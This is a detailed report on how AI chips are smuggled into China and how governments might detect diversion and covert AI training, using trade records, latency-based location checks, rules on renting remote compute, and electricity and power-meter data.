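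Gigabyte says it doesn't know how the rack got to Shanghai. The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer* reports that the company had required written assurances against diversion and that no US official had contacted it about the rack by 30 November. Newsbricks' *Gigabyte AI Server With 72 Nvidia Chips Found in China* adds that the customer is not one of the seven companies on the new blacklist. Newsbricks is a little-known site, but if it is right, another buyer in Malaysia deserves investigation.

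Bloomberg also found that the serial numbers of 22 Dell servers Aperia had bought in Singapore matched those in documents from a Shanghai company that Huang founded, according to Business Today. The servers contained Nvidia's H800, a chip that the United States restricted in 2023, so their legal status depends on when they entered China.

Reuters searched more widely, in a credit registry run by China's central bank. It found up to 764 AI servers and modules, worth $270 million, that companies linked to Huang had used to raise finance. The Straits Times' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed US$270 million in AI servers in China* notes that the entries don't show whether the servers held prohibited chips or how they reached the country. Without a serial number or an exact model, an entry shows only that someone owned a valuable server.

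Investigators can also trace chips through public contracts. C4ADS read contracts of Chinese universities and research institutes from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found purchases of at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for about $1.7 million. According to C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), the chips were often part of large orders covering many products and vendors, which makes them harder for regulators to notice. Costello (2026), at the data company WireScreen, examined more than 3,800 military and government procurement records and traced a network of 374 companies. Many of the records openly named the Nvidia products.

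Fifty-six chips could not support a large project. At the earlier rate, they would need almost 18 months to perform 10^24 operations. C4ADS says its figures almost certainly understate the flow, because they cover only a few months and only chips named in documents. The records also cover buyers such as universities and army units, which publish tenders because Chinese rules and habits require it, while a private company can buy chips without one. The managers of a secret state project would have strong reasons to keep its purchases out of public databases and avoid commercial loans.

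Such a project might also have help getting its chips. Buckley and Barnes report in *China's spies set sights on AI chips years before Nvidia scandal* that China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian spy agency, has set up a team to help Chinese companies acquire or smuggle chips. The report relies on officials' accounts, and no public evidence shows how many chips the team has obtained. If the accounts are accurate, customs officers and corporate compliance staff face an intelligence service as well as traders seeking profit.

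### Why large flows went unnoticed for so long

The known cases differ enormously in size. At $30,000 a chip, which is roughly what the Chinese universities paid, they compare as follows.

| Case | Value of hardware | Rough size in H100s | Main evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed | $4.6 billion imported | 150,000 | Trade data, Nvidia's sales records, site visits | Under investigation; company denies wrongdoing |
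| Supermicro indictment | $2.5 billion bought; at least $510 million allegedly diverted | 80,000 bought; 17,000 diverted | End-user papers, warehouse video | Three men charged |
| Aperia and related firms, Singapore | About $390 million in the first charges | 13,000 | Anonymous tip, end-user statements | Awaiting trial |
| Operation Gatekeeper | At least $160 million | 5,000 | Payments from China, misdescribed goods | One man and his company pleaded guilty; two others charged |
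| C4ADS shipments | $13.4 million | 450 | Trade data | Research finding |
| C4ADS contracts | $1.7 million | 56 (actual count) | Public tenders | Research finding |

The network in Operation Gatekeeper was much smaller than Megaspeed, but in eight months it handled enough chips for a training run of 10^25 FLOP. Another alleged scheme, now being prosecuted by the Justice Department in Florida, ran from September 2023 to November 2025. The government has charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations since President Trump returned to office.

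One reason for the delays is that much of the route was legal, or at least needed no permission. Until November 2026, the United States required no licence to send advanced chips to most companies in Malaysia or Singapore, so BIS had no application to examine. Malaysia still lets Speedmatrix import them without a permit and has required one for re-export only since July 2025. One of Megaspeed's reported suppliers was Aivres, the renamed American subsidiary of the blacklisted Chinese server maker Inspur. The blacklisting did not cover Aivres, which kept buying from Nvidia. An official who looked at one of these transactions alone might have found nothing wrong.

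Each government had only part of the evidence. Singapore's law minister, K. Shanmugam, said his country had "no visibility beyond our borders" once the servers had left for Malaysia. Singapore says Supermicro gave Singaporean police "limited cooperation". It says it has repeatedly asked the US Justice Department and the FBI since September 2025 for help in obtaining records from the company, but has received little help. Malaysia's trade minister said on 10 November 2026 that his ministry had seen no evidence against Speedmatrix, but the ministry announced an investigation three days later.

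Sellers had the most complete records but less reason than anyone to check them for diverted chips. In May 2025, the same month that Commerce asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed records, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation to Alice Huang), said there was "no evidence" of chip diversion. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has since publicly asked whether Nvidia knew its client. Nvidia has set up a committee to oversee export controls, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), and says it will not service or update diverted products.

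BIS also lacks the resources to monitor every export or investigate every possible violation, an enforcement official admitted in a speech, so each investigation it opens means passing over another. CNAS reported in 2023 that one export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. That number may have changed, but a single officer could have inspected only a small fraction of the servers arriving in Malaysia.

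Staffing doesn't explain the whole delay. BIS had noticed Megaspeed by 2024 and visited it in June 2025, but didn't add it to the Entity List until November 2026, after two weeks of heavy press coverage. Commerce had added nobody to the list since October 2025. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, demanded an explanation, and Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, accused the department of delaying despite repeated national security warnings. Prosecutors sometimes prefer to keep a suspect off a public list while they gather evidence, which may have been a factor here, but Megaspeed had known about the investigation since the agents' visit. In this case, the government seems to have been better at detecting the problem than at deciding how to respond.

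The November 2026 rule should give BIS earlier warning. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American-owned companies that file reports, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. A large order from a young company in Johor would now normally reach a licensing officer before the servers leave the factory. Someone still has to read the applications and verify them. Smugglers shut out of Southeast Asia may also move to other countries, a possibility that Hanna Dohmen, an analyst at Georgetown University, raised with the *Financial Times*.

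## Chips that report their location and checks on who rents them

Sales and customs records show where a chip was supposed to go. Location verification provides evidence of where a running chip is now by measuring how long its replies take to arrive over a network. Because no signal moves faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Researchers have built a rudimentary version for the H100, Nvidia offers software based on the same idea, and Congress may soon require some kind of location check on exported chips.

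### Measuring distance by delay

The method needs a "landmark", which is a trusted server at a known address. The landmark sends the chip a random number, called a challenge. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns the result. The landmark confirms the signature and notes how long the exchange took, which limits how far away the chip can be:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

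Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives 1 millisecond after the challenge left, the signal covered at most 200 km there and back, so the chip is at most 100 km away. It is usually closer, because cables rarely run straight and the chip takes time to sign the reply.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives an example based on real network timings and a landmark server in Osaka. A chip in Tokyo replies in 9.3 milliseconds, which puts it within 933 km of the server, and China lies outside that circle. If the buyer resells the chip to a company in Shanghai, the reply takes 48.5 milliseconds. The circle's radius then grows to 4,848 km, and the circle includes both Japan and China.

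A quick reply therefore proves that the chip is near the landmark, but a slow one proves very little, because the chip may be far away or may just have a slow connection. Internet routes depend as much on commercial agreements between networks as on geography. IAPS gives a round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is nine times as far from Seoul. A 356-millisecond reply shows only that the chip is within 35,600 km of the landmark, which is true of everywhere on Earth.

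A regulator can set a maximum reply time for each landmark. China's Hainan island is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip that answers a Singaporean landmark within 19 milliseconds can't be there or on the Chinese mainland. A chip that misses the limit should be investigated, though it may not have been smuggled. Ruling out a country is harder when its border is close. Gdansk in Poland is only about 100 km from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, so a landmark in Gdansk would need a reply in under a millisecond.

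Several landmarks narrow the area, because the chip must lie where all their circles overlap, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains. Some research systems with very good coverage have reached a median error below 10 km. Satellite positioning would be more precise, but reception inside data centres is poor and the signals are easy to fake.

The timing shows only that some device near the landmark answered. The signature ties the answer to a particular chip only while the key stays secret, because anyone who extracted the key could make another machine answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart regard this as the main security problem and think that chips probably need better protection against tampering before states could rely on the method in a treaty.

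IAPS expects delay checks to deter most commercial smugglers, who would have to keep up a consistent deception for years. It does not expect them to stop a government that has ample resources and doesn't mind being caught. A regulator could calculate the distance by assuming that the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum, since no signal can travel faster, but IAPS thinks that more than half of the chips that are where their owners say they are might then fail the test.

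The method is cheap. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) puts the cost at under $1 million for the chips' built-in software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. The main gap is that a chip can't respond to a location check while it is in a crate, so servers diverted before installation, as prosecutors allege in the Supermicro case, would never send a suspicious reply.

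With a register of serial numbers and owners, which Avellar and Grunewald recommend, BIS could list the chips that should reply to a location check but don't. Many would be broken, in storage or waiting for a power connection, so the list would be a starting point for inspections. Inspectors could also test chips on site by having them sign a challenge, which a non-working replica can't do.

With such a register, BIS could also pick a serial number at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby US embassy. Avellar and Grunewald rate these requests as highly effective, though nobody has tried them. If a tenth of a company's chips were missing, 22 random requests would have a 90 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Data centres already swap out faulty chips, at a rate of about 0.45 per cent a year in one fleet of 1,056, so the extra disruption should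 be small.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a location or inventory check on advanced chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that by November the Senate had put it in its version of the annual defence bill.

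Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval the measure needed agreed to keep it in the final package. Congress has not yet passed the package, but it has passed one every year for more than half a century.

The Act may not lead to delay checks on every chip. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) would also have accepted periodic site audits, or certificates from American companies that keep secure control of their chips. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes a similar choice between inspections, sworn statements and signals from the chip. Signals are the hardest of these to evade, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown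 University, concluded in September that they are also the cheapest. If Commerce lets companies choose sworn statements, it will be relying on the kind of document that smugglers already falsify.

The chip industry's trade association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its requirements untested and possibly unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply. He concedes they never put this in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed it.

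Nvidia's actions since then support Foster's account. Its Fleet Intelligence software, which it presented in December 2025, runs on a customer's servers and reports their condition to an Nvidia cloud service. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* cites a company official who said the software would estimate a chip's location from delays in communication with Nvidia's servers.

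The software was optional until 30 November 2026, when Nvidia announced that it would become compulsory for companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips, known as "neoclouds". Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that BIS audits will use the records. Nvidia also promised to keep checking customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

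The software covers more than 100,000 chips so far. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), Nvidia has not said when the new requirement will start or exactly how an audit would confirm locations. The software can cryptographically confirm the identity of Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, but not of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200 and makes up many of the chips in the known smuggling cases. The H100 prototype suggests that this limit comes more from the software than from the hardware.

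A company that has diverted its chips is unlikely to run Nvidia's software on them. The requirement is more useful for helping BIS recognise honest customers, so it can focus its few inspectors on buyers whose chips don't appear in the system.

### The dispute over back doors

China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia over whether location features could give the United States access to secure systems, according to TRT World. Nvidia denies this, and said in a statement about Fleet Intelligence that its chips contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches (ways to disable a device remotely) or back doors (hidden ways into a computer system).

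Nvidia had made a similar argument against American politicians who wanted a kill switch. The company said the feature would give hackers a way in and that no secret back door is a good one, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* extends the objection to location checks, arguing that they could weaken the systems that American and allied users depend on.

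Supporters reply that the bill doesn't require this. *The Chip Security Act*, by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes a clause saying the bill may not be read as requiring "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. A delay check only needs the chip to sign a number, and it reveals a rough location without accessing the customer's data or models.

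The reply answers the charge about kill switches fairly well. It answers the broader security concern less well, because any program that runs on every server and communicates with an outside company gives attackers a new target. But Nvidia has accepted that risk with Fleet Intelligence, so it can't easily argue that the risk is prohibitive. Nvidia has released the part of Fleet Intelligence that runs on customers' servers as open source, so outsiders can look for flaws.

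Chinese officials also have some reason to worry about later rules. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require each advanced chip to confirm it has a valid licence before it connects. IAPS lists remote shutdown among the possible later uses of location data. Whatever the current bill says, a buyer in Shanghai or Riyadh might reasonably see a location check as a step towards letting the United States block or shut down its computers.

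### Renting chips from abroad

A restricted customer can still use a chip that passes every location check. An engineer in Beijing can rent servers in Johor, upload a program and training data, and download the finished model. No chip crosses a border, so customs officers have no shipment to inspect. American export law mostly regulated the movement of hardware, and for years Chinese companies could legally rent chips they were barred from buying.

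BIS narrowed this gap with an interim rule released on 16 November 2026, which took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to a company based in China or another restricted country. The rule also covers companies based elsewhere whose ultimate parent is in one of those countries, according to the National Law Review (2026).

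TPP multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 16,000. The threshold equals about 750 H100s. A customer using Nvidia's newer GB200 racks would pass the threshold at the fifth rack.

Running for 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation, 750 H100s can perform:

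750 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP

| Training run | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP (proposed limit on further training of an existing model) | 4 days |
| 10^24 FLOP (ban proposed by Scher and colleagues) | 39 days |
| 4 × 10^24 FLOP (DeepSeek-R1) | 5 months |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU notice) | 13 months |
| 10^26 FLOP (repealed US reporting duty) | 10 to 11 years |

The threshold is low enough to stop a Chinese company from renting enough chips at one site to train a frontier model. A customer just below it could still train a model that matches DeepSeek-R1 within half a year, or adapt a published model in a few days. Training with 8-bit numbers could roughly halve these times without changing the TPP, because the chip does twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long.

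BIS counts "linked" data centres together if they share resources or balance work between them, so an operator can't stay below the threshold by splitting one cluster across two buildings. The rule also covers customers in unrestricted countries that train models for a restricted company, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Computing used only for a commercial recommendation system, such as one that suggests products to shoppers, can be exempt if the supplier files details with BIS.

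The licensing duty continues after delivery. If a data centre in Thailand buys chips for local customers and later rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, it has to get a licence at that point. Data centres that already had such customers must obtain one by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date. This requirement should produce useful evidence, because operators will have to declare large Chinese customers, stop serving them or break the law.

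The rule does not require a licence for shipments to American-owned recipients in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, provided BIS receives monthly reports, each due on the first business day of the following month. Katten reads the rule as making the exporter responsible for these reports. Each report must name the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination and any further end users, and give the model, total processing performance (TPP) and number of chips. BIS could therefore build a fairly complete list of new deliveries to these five countries, where it previously had to ask sellers for their records.

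Malaysia's plan to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use would provide matching information from the importing country. Officials could compare the two figures if they also knew the type of chip, since newer models use more electricity per chip. At about 1.3 kW per chip, a site that declares 10,000 H100s should draw about 13 MW at full load. If it never exceeds 5 MW, the chips may be idle, not yet installed or somewhere else.

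Figures on chip imports and power use would have been useful to Malaysian officials in the Megaspeed case, where press reports describe the company importing more chips than its data centres hold. Comparing these figures works only if the operator reports honestly or officials can check with the customs service and the power company. The comparison can't identify the customers, since a chip draws the same power whoever rents it.

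### Finding out who the customer is

The November rule depends on know-your-customer checks. A chip supplier must ask the data centre how it screens its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns them. If the data centre refuses to answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt. "Knowledge" also includes awareness that something is highly probable, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), so deliberately not asking does not protect a supplier.

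BIS's January 2026 policy on the H200 and its equivalents, published in the Federal Register, places a similar duty on Chinese buyers, who must screen their own customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. American officials would find this screening much harder to verify in China than in Singapore.

For riskier customers, Avellar and Grunewald recommend that a company collect the names of the customer's owners and directors, compare them with government blacklists, and search commercial databases for hidden links. An accredited auditor would then confirm that the company had done these checks. Companies already do simpler versions of them, but no accreditation scheme for auditors exists yet.

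These checks fail most often because company registers record legal ownership, which may not show who controls the company. A nominee can hold shares for someone else, and some countries don't publish owners' names. Databases also go out of date, and a customer that was independent when it signed the contract may have a Chinese parent company a year later. A front company with a plausible line of business can pass a check on whether its orders fit that business. Avellar and Grunewald rate ownership checks as moderately effective and line-of-business checks as weak, though they base these ratings on judgement, not tests.

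Lawyers also describe the ownership test in different ways. The National Law Review and Katten say it depends on where the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. Jones Day describes a broader test that includes companies owned or controlled by individuals in a restricted country. The broader test would clearly cover a Singaporean company whose only shareholder lives in Shanghai, but the narrower one might not. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could settle the point in a final rule.

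Even a perfect ownership check would miss a customer that spread its work over several unrelated providers, because each would see only its own share. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies exchange warning signs, as banks do to detect fraud. They also propose that providers report each large customer's total FLOP twice a year, calculated from the number of chips, the hours of use and the utilisation. A provider has much better data for this than an outside analyst. If a customer runs 750 H100s for 100 days, the provider's billing records will show 1.8 million chip-hours, and the provider may be able to measure utilisation directly.

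Such reports would also cover customers that the November rule does not. An American or Malaysian company that secretly trains a model on rented chips has no restricted owner, so it can pass every ownership check. Its provider would still know how much computing power it had used, but no current US rule requires the provider to tell the government.

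## Electricity records and power meters

A company that owns its chips has no cloud provider that could report its computing, but it usually has an electricity supplier. The supplier measures the building's electricity use for billing and may have known the site's planned size for years. Utilities already use their meters to find people who steal power for crypto mining. Researchers have proposed searching the same records for covert AI projects, though no government has said it does this.

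### From the connection request to the bill

The first record is usually a request for a grid connection. The developer tells the utility where the site is, how many megawatts it needs and when, and engineers check whether the local lines can carry the load. The request comes before construction, so it is one of the few kinds of evidence that could expose a project before training starts. But many requests never lead to construction, because developers often apply in several places and build in one.

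The site needs transformers, which lower the grid's voltage to a level the equipment can use, and usually diesel generators for backup. Large transformers can take years to arrive, and their makers keep records of orders. Fuel suppliers record deliveries for the generators, though a backup generator that rarely runs needs little fuel.

Once the servers are running, the monthly bill shows the total electricity used and often the highest demand. An interval meter also records consumption every 15 to 60 minutes, which shows how the load changes over the day. The 10^26 FLOP run on 29,000 H100s would draw 38 MW for 100 days and use about 91,000 MWh, the annual consumption of more than 8,000 American homes. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $7 million, which is less than 1 per cent of the price of the chips but large enough to be conspicuous to the utility.

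### Which sites have a flat load

A data centre's electricity load stays high and nearly level during a long training run because the chips work through the night, whereas an office uses most of its electricity during working hours. Koopmanschap and Barten find that many other customers share the data centre's pattern. Crypto mines are the closest match because they also house many chips that run continuously.

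| Steady load | Largest 100-day run on H100s | Data centres of at least this size | Other sites with similar loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 335 to 1,325 worldwide | Crypto mines, smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants |
| 1 MW | 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP | Between 1,325 and 30,000 worldwide | Cold stores, telephone exchanges, large hospitals, supermarkets |
| 0.1 MW | 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 10,000 to 30,000 worldwide | Millions of mid-size businesses in the United States alone |

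The data centre counts come from a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, who put the chance that the true number fell within the 10 MW range at 70 per cent. They thought their estimate was probably too low because their data lacked many Chinese sites and companies' private data centres.

The low end is now out of date. Tom's Hardware's *403 hyperscale US data centers used staggering 82 Terawatts of electricity* reports that a Harvard-led study confirmed 403 very large sites in the United States alone, with a median capacity of 36 MW. The researchers started with 675 candidates from a commercial database and checked them against satellite images and maps of building footprints. Their study period ended in April 2025. TechRadar's *So much for green AI* cites estimates of about 5,000 American data centres of all sizes, with at least 1,500 more under construction.

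Nobody officially counts how much electricity these sites use. The Harvard team estimated that they use about 82 TWh a year by multiplying each site's capacity by an assumed level of use. That is 58 per cent of what the 403 sites would consume if they ran constantly at full capacity. If the assumption is right, an analyst without meter readings who assumed a site ran at full capacity would overestimate its electricity use by about 70 per cent.

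Data centres also don't always draw a flat load. *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at an Oracle site in which software slowed or paused less urgent jobs during a period of strain on the grid, cutting the site's power use by 25 per cent for three hours. Large operators often schedule training for hours when electricity is plentiful. A search for flat loads would therefore miss some data centres while flagging cold stores and paper mills.

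A utility knows who its customers are, so it can shorten the list by looking for loads that don't fit a customer's declared business. A steady 5 MW, for example, is normal for a frozen-food warehouse but odd for a furniture shop. Virginia has 142 of the 403 sites in the Harvard study and Wyoming has two, so a new 36 MW load would attract more attention in Wyoming. But electricity records alone would give no reason to suspect a covert project inside a registered data centre, because its load would fit the declared business.

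### How Malaysia finds illegal crypto mines

Malaysia has the closest working precedent. Bitcoin miners run specialised chips day and night to earn new coins, and electricity is their main running cost, so some of them steal it. The theft is illegal, but mining itself is legal in Malaysia if the operator registers and meets rules such as energy audits, according to The Standard's *Illegal crypto mining drained 1 bn of Malaysian power ministry*.

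The national utility, Tenaga Nasional Berhad (TNB), is testing meters on the transformers that supply each neighbourhood. The Vibes' *TNB reports RM4.57 billion loss from illegal electricity use in cryptocurrency mining* (2025) explains that these meters help it find abnormal consumption and gaps in the energy accounts. The calculation is simple:

missing energy = energy through the transformer − customers' meter readings − normal losses in the wires

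If a transformer supplies 500 MWh in a month, its customers' meters record a total of 430 MWh, and normal losses are 20 MWh, then 50 MWh is unaccounted for. That equals a constant load of about 70 kW, which somebody on that transformer is using without paying.

The Star's *Billions lost to Bitcoin farms* (2025) reports that TNB also installs smart meters that detect tampering and keeps a database of the owners and tenants of suspicious premises. TNB uses the database to guide inspections, carries out raids with the police, the tax authority and other agencies, and asks the public for tips. Recording both owners and tenants is useful because the tenant running the machines often isn't the account holder. Malay Mail's *Bitcoin mining electricity theft costs Malaysia RM700m a year, says deputy minister* (2026) reports that a deputy energy minister has advised landlords to transfer electricity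 accounts to their tenants, since owners may otherwise be held responsible for the theft.

TNB identified 13,827 premises between 2020 and August 2025 and put its losses at RM4.57 billion, a little over $1 billion. Since 2022 the authorities have seized more than 75,000 machines and arrested 629 people, according to The Star's *Over 75,000 crypto mining machines seized, 629 arrested since 2022* (2026). A modern mining machine draws about 3.3 kW, so 75,000 of them could draw roughly 250 MW if they all ran at once.

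Most individual sites are tiny. In July 2026 police in Johor, the state with Malaysia's largest cluster of data centres, raided three houses and a shop-house and seized 71 Bitcoin mining machines. Malay Mail's *Johor police arrest three, seize 71 Bitcoin mining machines* (2026) reports that the miners had bypassed the meters for about a month and that TNB estimated its loss at RM67,502. At 3.3 kW per machine, the buildings drew about 60 kW each on average, enough to run some 45 H100s. Investigators found these sites even though they were less than a hundredth of the size at which satellite images become reliable.

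TNB found the miners largely because they were stealing electricity. An AI project that pays its bills leaves no missing energy, so the most precise part of TNB's method would not detect it. Abnormal consumption, mismatched tenants and tips would still help, but the published figures don't show how many of the 13,827 premises TNB found in those ways, and nobody knows how many it missed. Years of raids have not stopped the theft. Losses averaged about RM800 million a year up to August 2025, and the deputy minister put them at RM700 million a year in May 2026.

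### What American authorities collect

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical arm of the Energy Department, has tried to count crypto mines too. In early 2024 it published a map of 137 mining sites with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 MW, the largest using up to 500 MW. It compiled the map mostly from published information about individual sites because it had no survey of miners. A covert AI project drawing 38 MW would add less than half a per cent to the combined capacity.

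The EIA then used emergency powers to start a survey of the miners. Mining interests sued, calling the survey rushed and invasive, and the EIA halted it, according to CNA's *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use by data centers*. A federal judge in Texas had temporarily blocked the survey, and in a settlement the EIA agreed to destroy the answers it had received and invite public comment before trying again.

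The agency has been more cautious with data centres. In March 2026 it launched three pilot studies, in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, and identified 196 companies to question about at least one site each (EIA, 2026). In April it told Senator Elizabeth Warren that the rules governing the pilots required answers to be voluntary, and that it planned a mandatory survey with public notice and comment (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

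On 27 November the EIA proposed the survey, Form EIA-872. It would cover every American data centre with at least 1 MW of computing equipment, and the agency expects 1,400 responses a year. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) points out that the notice doesn't say whether companies would have to answer. The comment period ends on 26 January 2027.

A 1 MW threshold is low enough to include the 4 MW site that a 10^25 FLOP run would need, but the survey would still be a poor tool for finding covert projects. The EIA would collect each year's data in the following year, so it would learn about a run that began in January 2027 long after the run had finished. Under a confidentiality law, the agency would publish only totals and could not use the answers for anything except statistics unless the respondent agreed, so export investigators could not simply ask for the list.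 An operator trying to hide a data centre would presumably not respond to the survey.

Reports from utilities are harder for operators to evade. 蕃新聞's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026) reports that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has approved a proposal requiring utilities in PJM, the grid that serves 13 eastern states and Washington, DC, to report customers of 50 MW or more to a register of large loads. The same outlet reports that Congress passed a bill on 1 December that would have the Energy Information Administration add computing sites to Form 861, its existing survey of utilities.

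The PJM register would list the largest campuses, but its 50 MW threshold would miss many of the projects that proposed AI agreements would ban, including the 38 MW run. Grid operators chose the threshold because loads of that size can disturb the power system, which has little to do with how much AI training those loads can support.

Texas has gone furthest in questioning developers directly. On the governor's orders, its grid operator, ERCOT, sent more than 250 questions to over 400 data-centre projects, and 95 per cent replied. ERCOT then asked for permission to publish the individual answers, but by 3 December only six projects had said they were open to it, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). Some developers didn't want to reveal their exact locations, so ERCOT will now ask only for the county. Secrecy towards the public is evidently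 normal among lawful data centres, so investigators shouldn't treat it as a sign of guilt.

The European Union's energy efficiency directive already makes large data centres report their total energy use so that their efficiency can be measured. It covers sites with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment, half the American survey's proposed threshold, and exempts those that serve only defence or civil protection. Tanner and colleagues add that some lawyers read the AI Act as separately requiring developers to report a model's known or estimated energy consumption. The AI Office could compare that figure with the reported FLOP and question the developer about any large mismatch.

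These records don't help much in detecting a secret project run by a foreign government, which controls its own utilities. Wasil and colleagues suggest that an intelligence agency could obtain grid data through espionage or place devices that measure activity on the grid. As a precedent, they cite economists who compared China's reported growth with its electricity use to test whether officials exaggerated. But a 38 MW project would be far too small to stand out in China's national figures, so the agency would need data from the substation that supplies it.

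### What a meter reveals about the work inside

Suppose an inspector already knows about a data centre, has a trusted meter on its power supply, and wants to know whether the chips did anything besides the computing job the operator declared. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much undeclared work the chips could have done, given the meter reading.

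Every operation uses some energy, so the reading over a period is:

energy = operations × energy per operation + overhead

To calculate the number of operations from a meter reading, an inspector would subtract the overhead, which includes cooling and the power a chip draws while idle, and divide by the energy per operation. That energy varies. On an Nvidia A100, the researchers measured values from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. Most of the variation came from the number format, meaning how many bits the chip uses for each number. Even with 16-bit numbers throughout, the energy ranged from 1.1 to 2.2 picojoules, depending mainly on the values being multiplied. The overhead was also uncertain by 41 watts. One meter reading is therefore compatible with a wide range of operation counts.

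The researchers express that range as a ratio, β:

β = most undeclared work the reading cannot exclude ÷ most work the machine could do in the declared format

If β is 0, the meter reading rules out any undeclared work. If β is 1, the machine could have done extra work equal to its entire declared capacity over the period, and the inspector couldn't tell from the meter. In the worst case, β for the A100 is 1.16.

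The ratio can exceed 1 because its denominator counts operations in the declared 16-bit format, while the chip's peak speed is twice as high with 8-bit numbers. In the worst case, the declared job takes up 42 per cent of the machine's capacity. In the remaining 58 per cent of the time, the machine can do 0.58 × 2 = 1.16 times as many 8-bit operations as it could do 16-bit operations in the whole period. The ratio falls to zero when the declared job fills the whole period.

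The figure of 1.16 is an upper limit because it combines the least favourable value of every uncertain quantity, and the chip may not be able to reach them all at once. It falls to 0.91 if the manufacturer's peak speeds are replaced with the speeds the researchers measured. The researchers also ran pairs of jobs that used the same total energy but did different amounts of work, and the difference in work reached 0.41 of the machine's capacity. The true worst case therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16, and even 0.41 would be a serious gap for a treaty inspector.

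Further knowledge narrows the range. Each row below adds a condition to those above it.

| What the inspector knows or assumes | Upper limit on β |
|---|---|
| The meter reading and the declared job's number format | 1.16 |
| The energy the declared job needs, from running it again on the inspector's own chips at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
| Undeclared work uses at least as much energy per operation as the language-model computations the researchers tested | 0.071 |
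| The chip's overhead is that of a chip in use, not a cold one | 0.059 |

The second row depends on knowing the clock speed of the operator's chips, and Kimpson and colleagues say no deployable method can establish it today. Without the clock speed, rerunning the job leaves the limit at about 1. The third row depends on an assumption about what the operator would want to compute, based on two configurations of a single model layer. An inspector who relied on 0.059 would be trusting that assumption as well as the equipment.

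Even a small share of a large machine's capacity can be a lot of computing. Over 100 days, 29,000 H100s running at peak speed could perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations, and 5.9 per cent of that is 1.5 × 10^25, which would exceed the thresholds for an EU notice and two of the proposed bans. This is only a rough illustration, because the researchers tested individual A100s and have no equivalent calculation for a whole facility. A site's meter would also record electricity used for cooling and lost in power conversion, which would increase the uncertainty.

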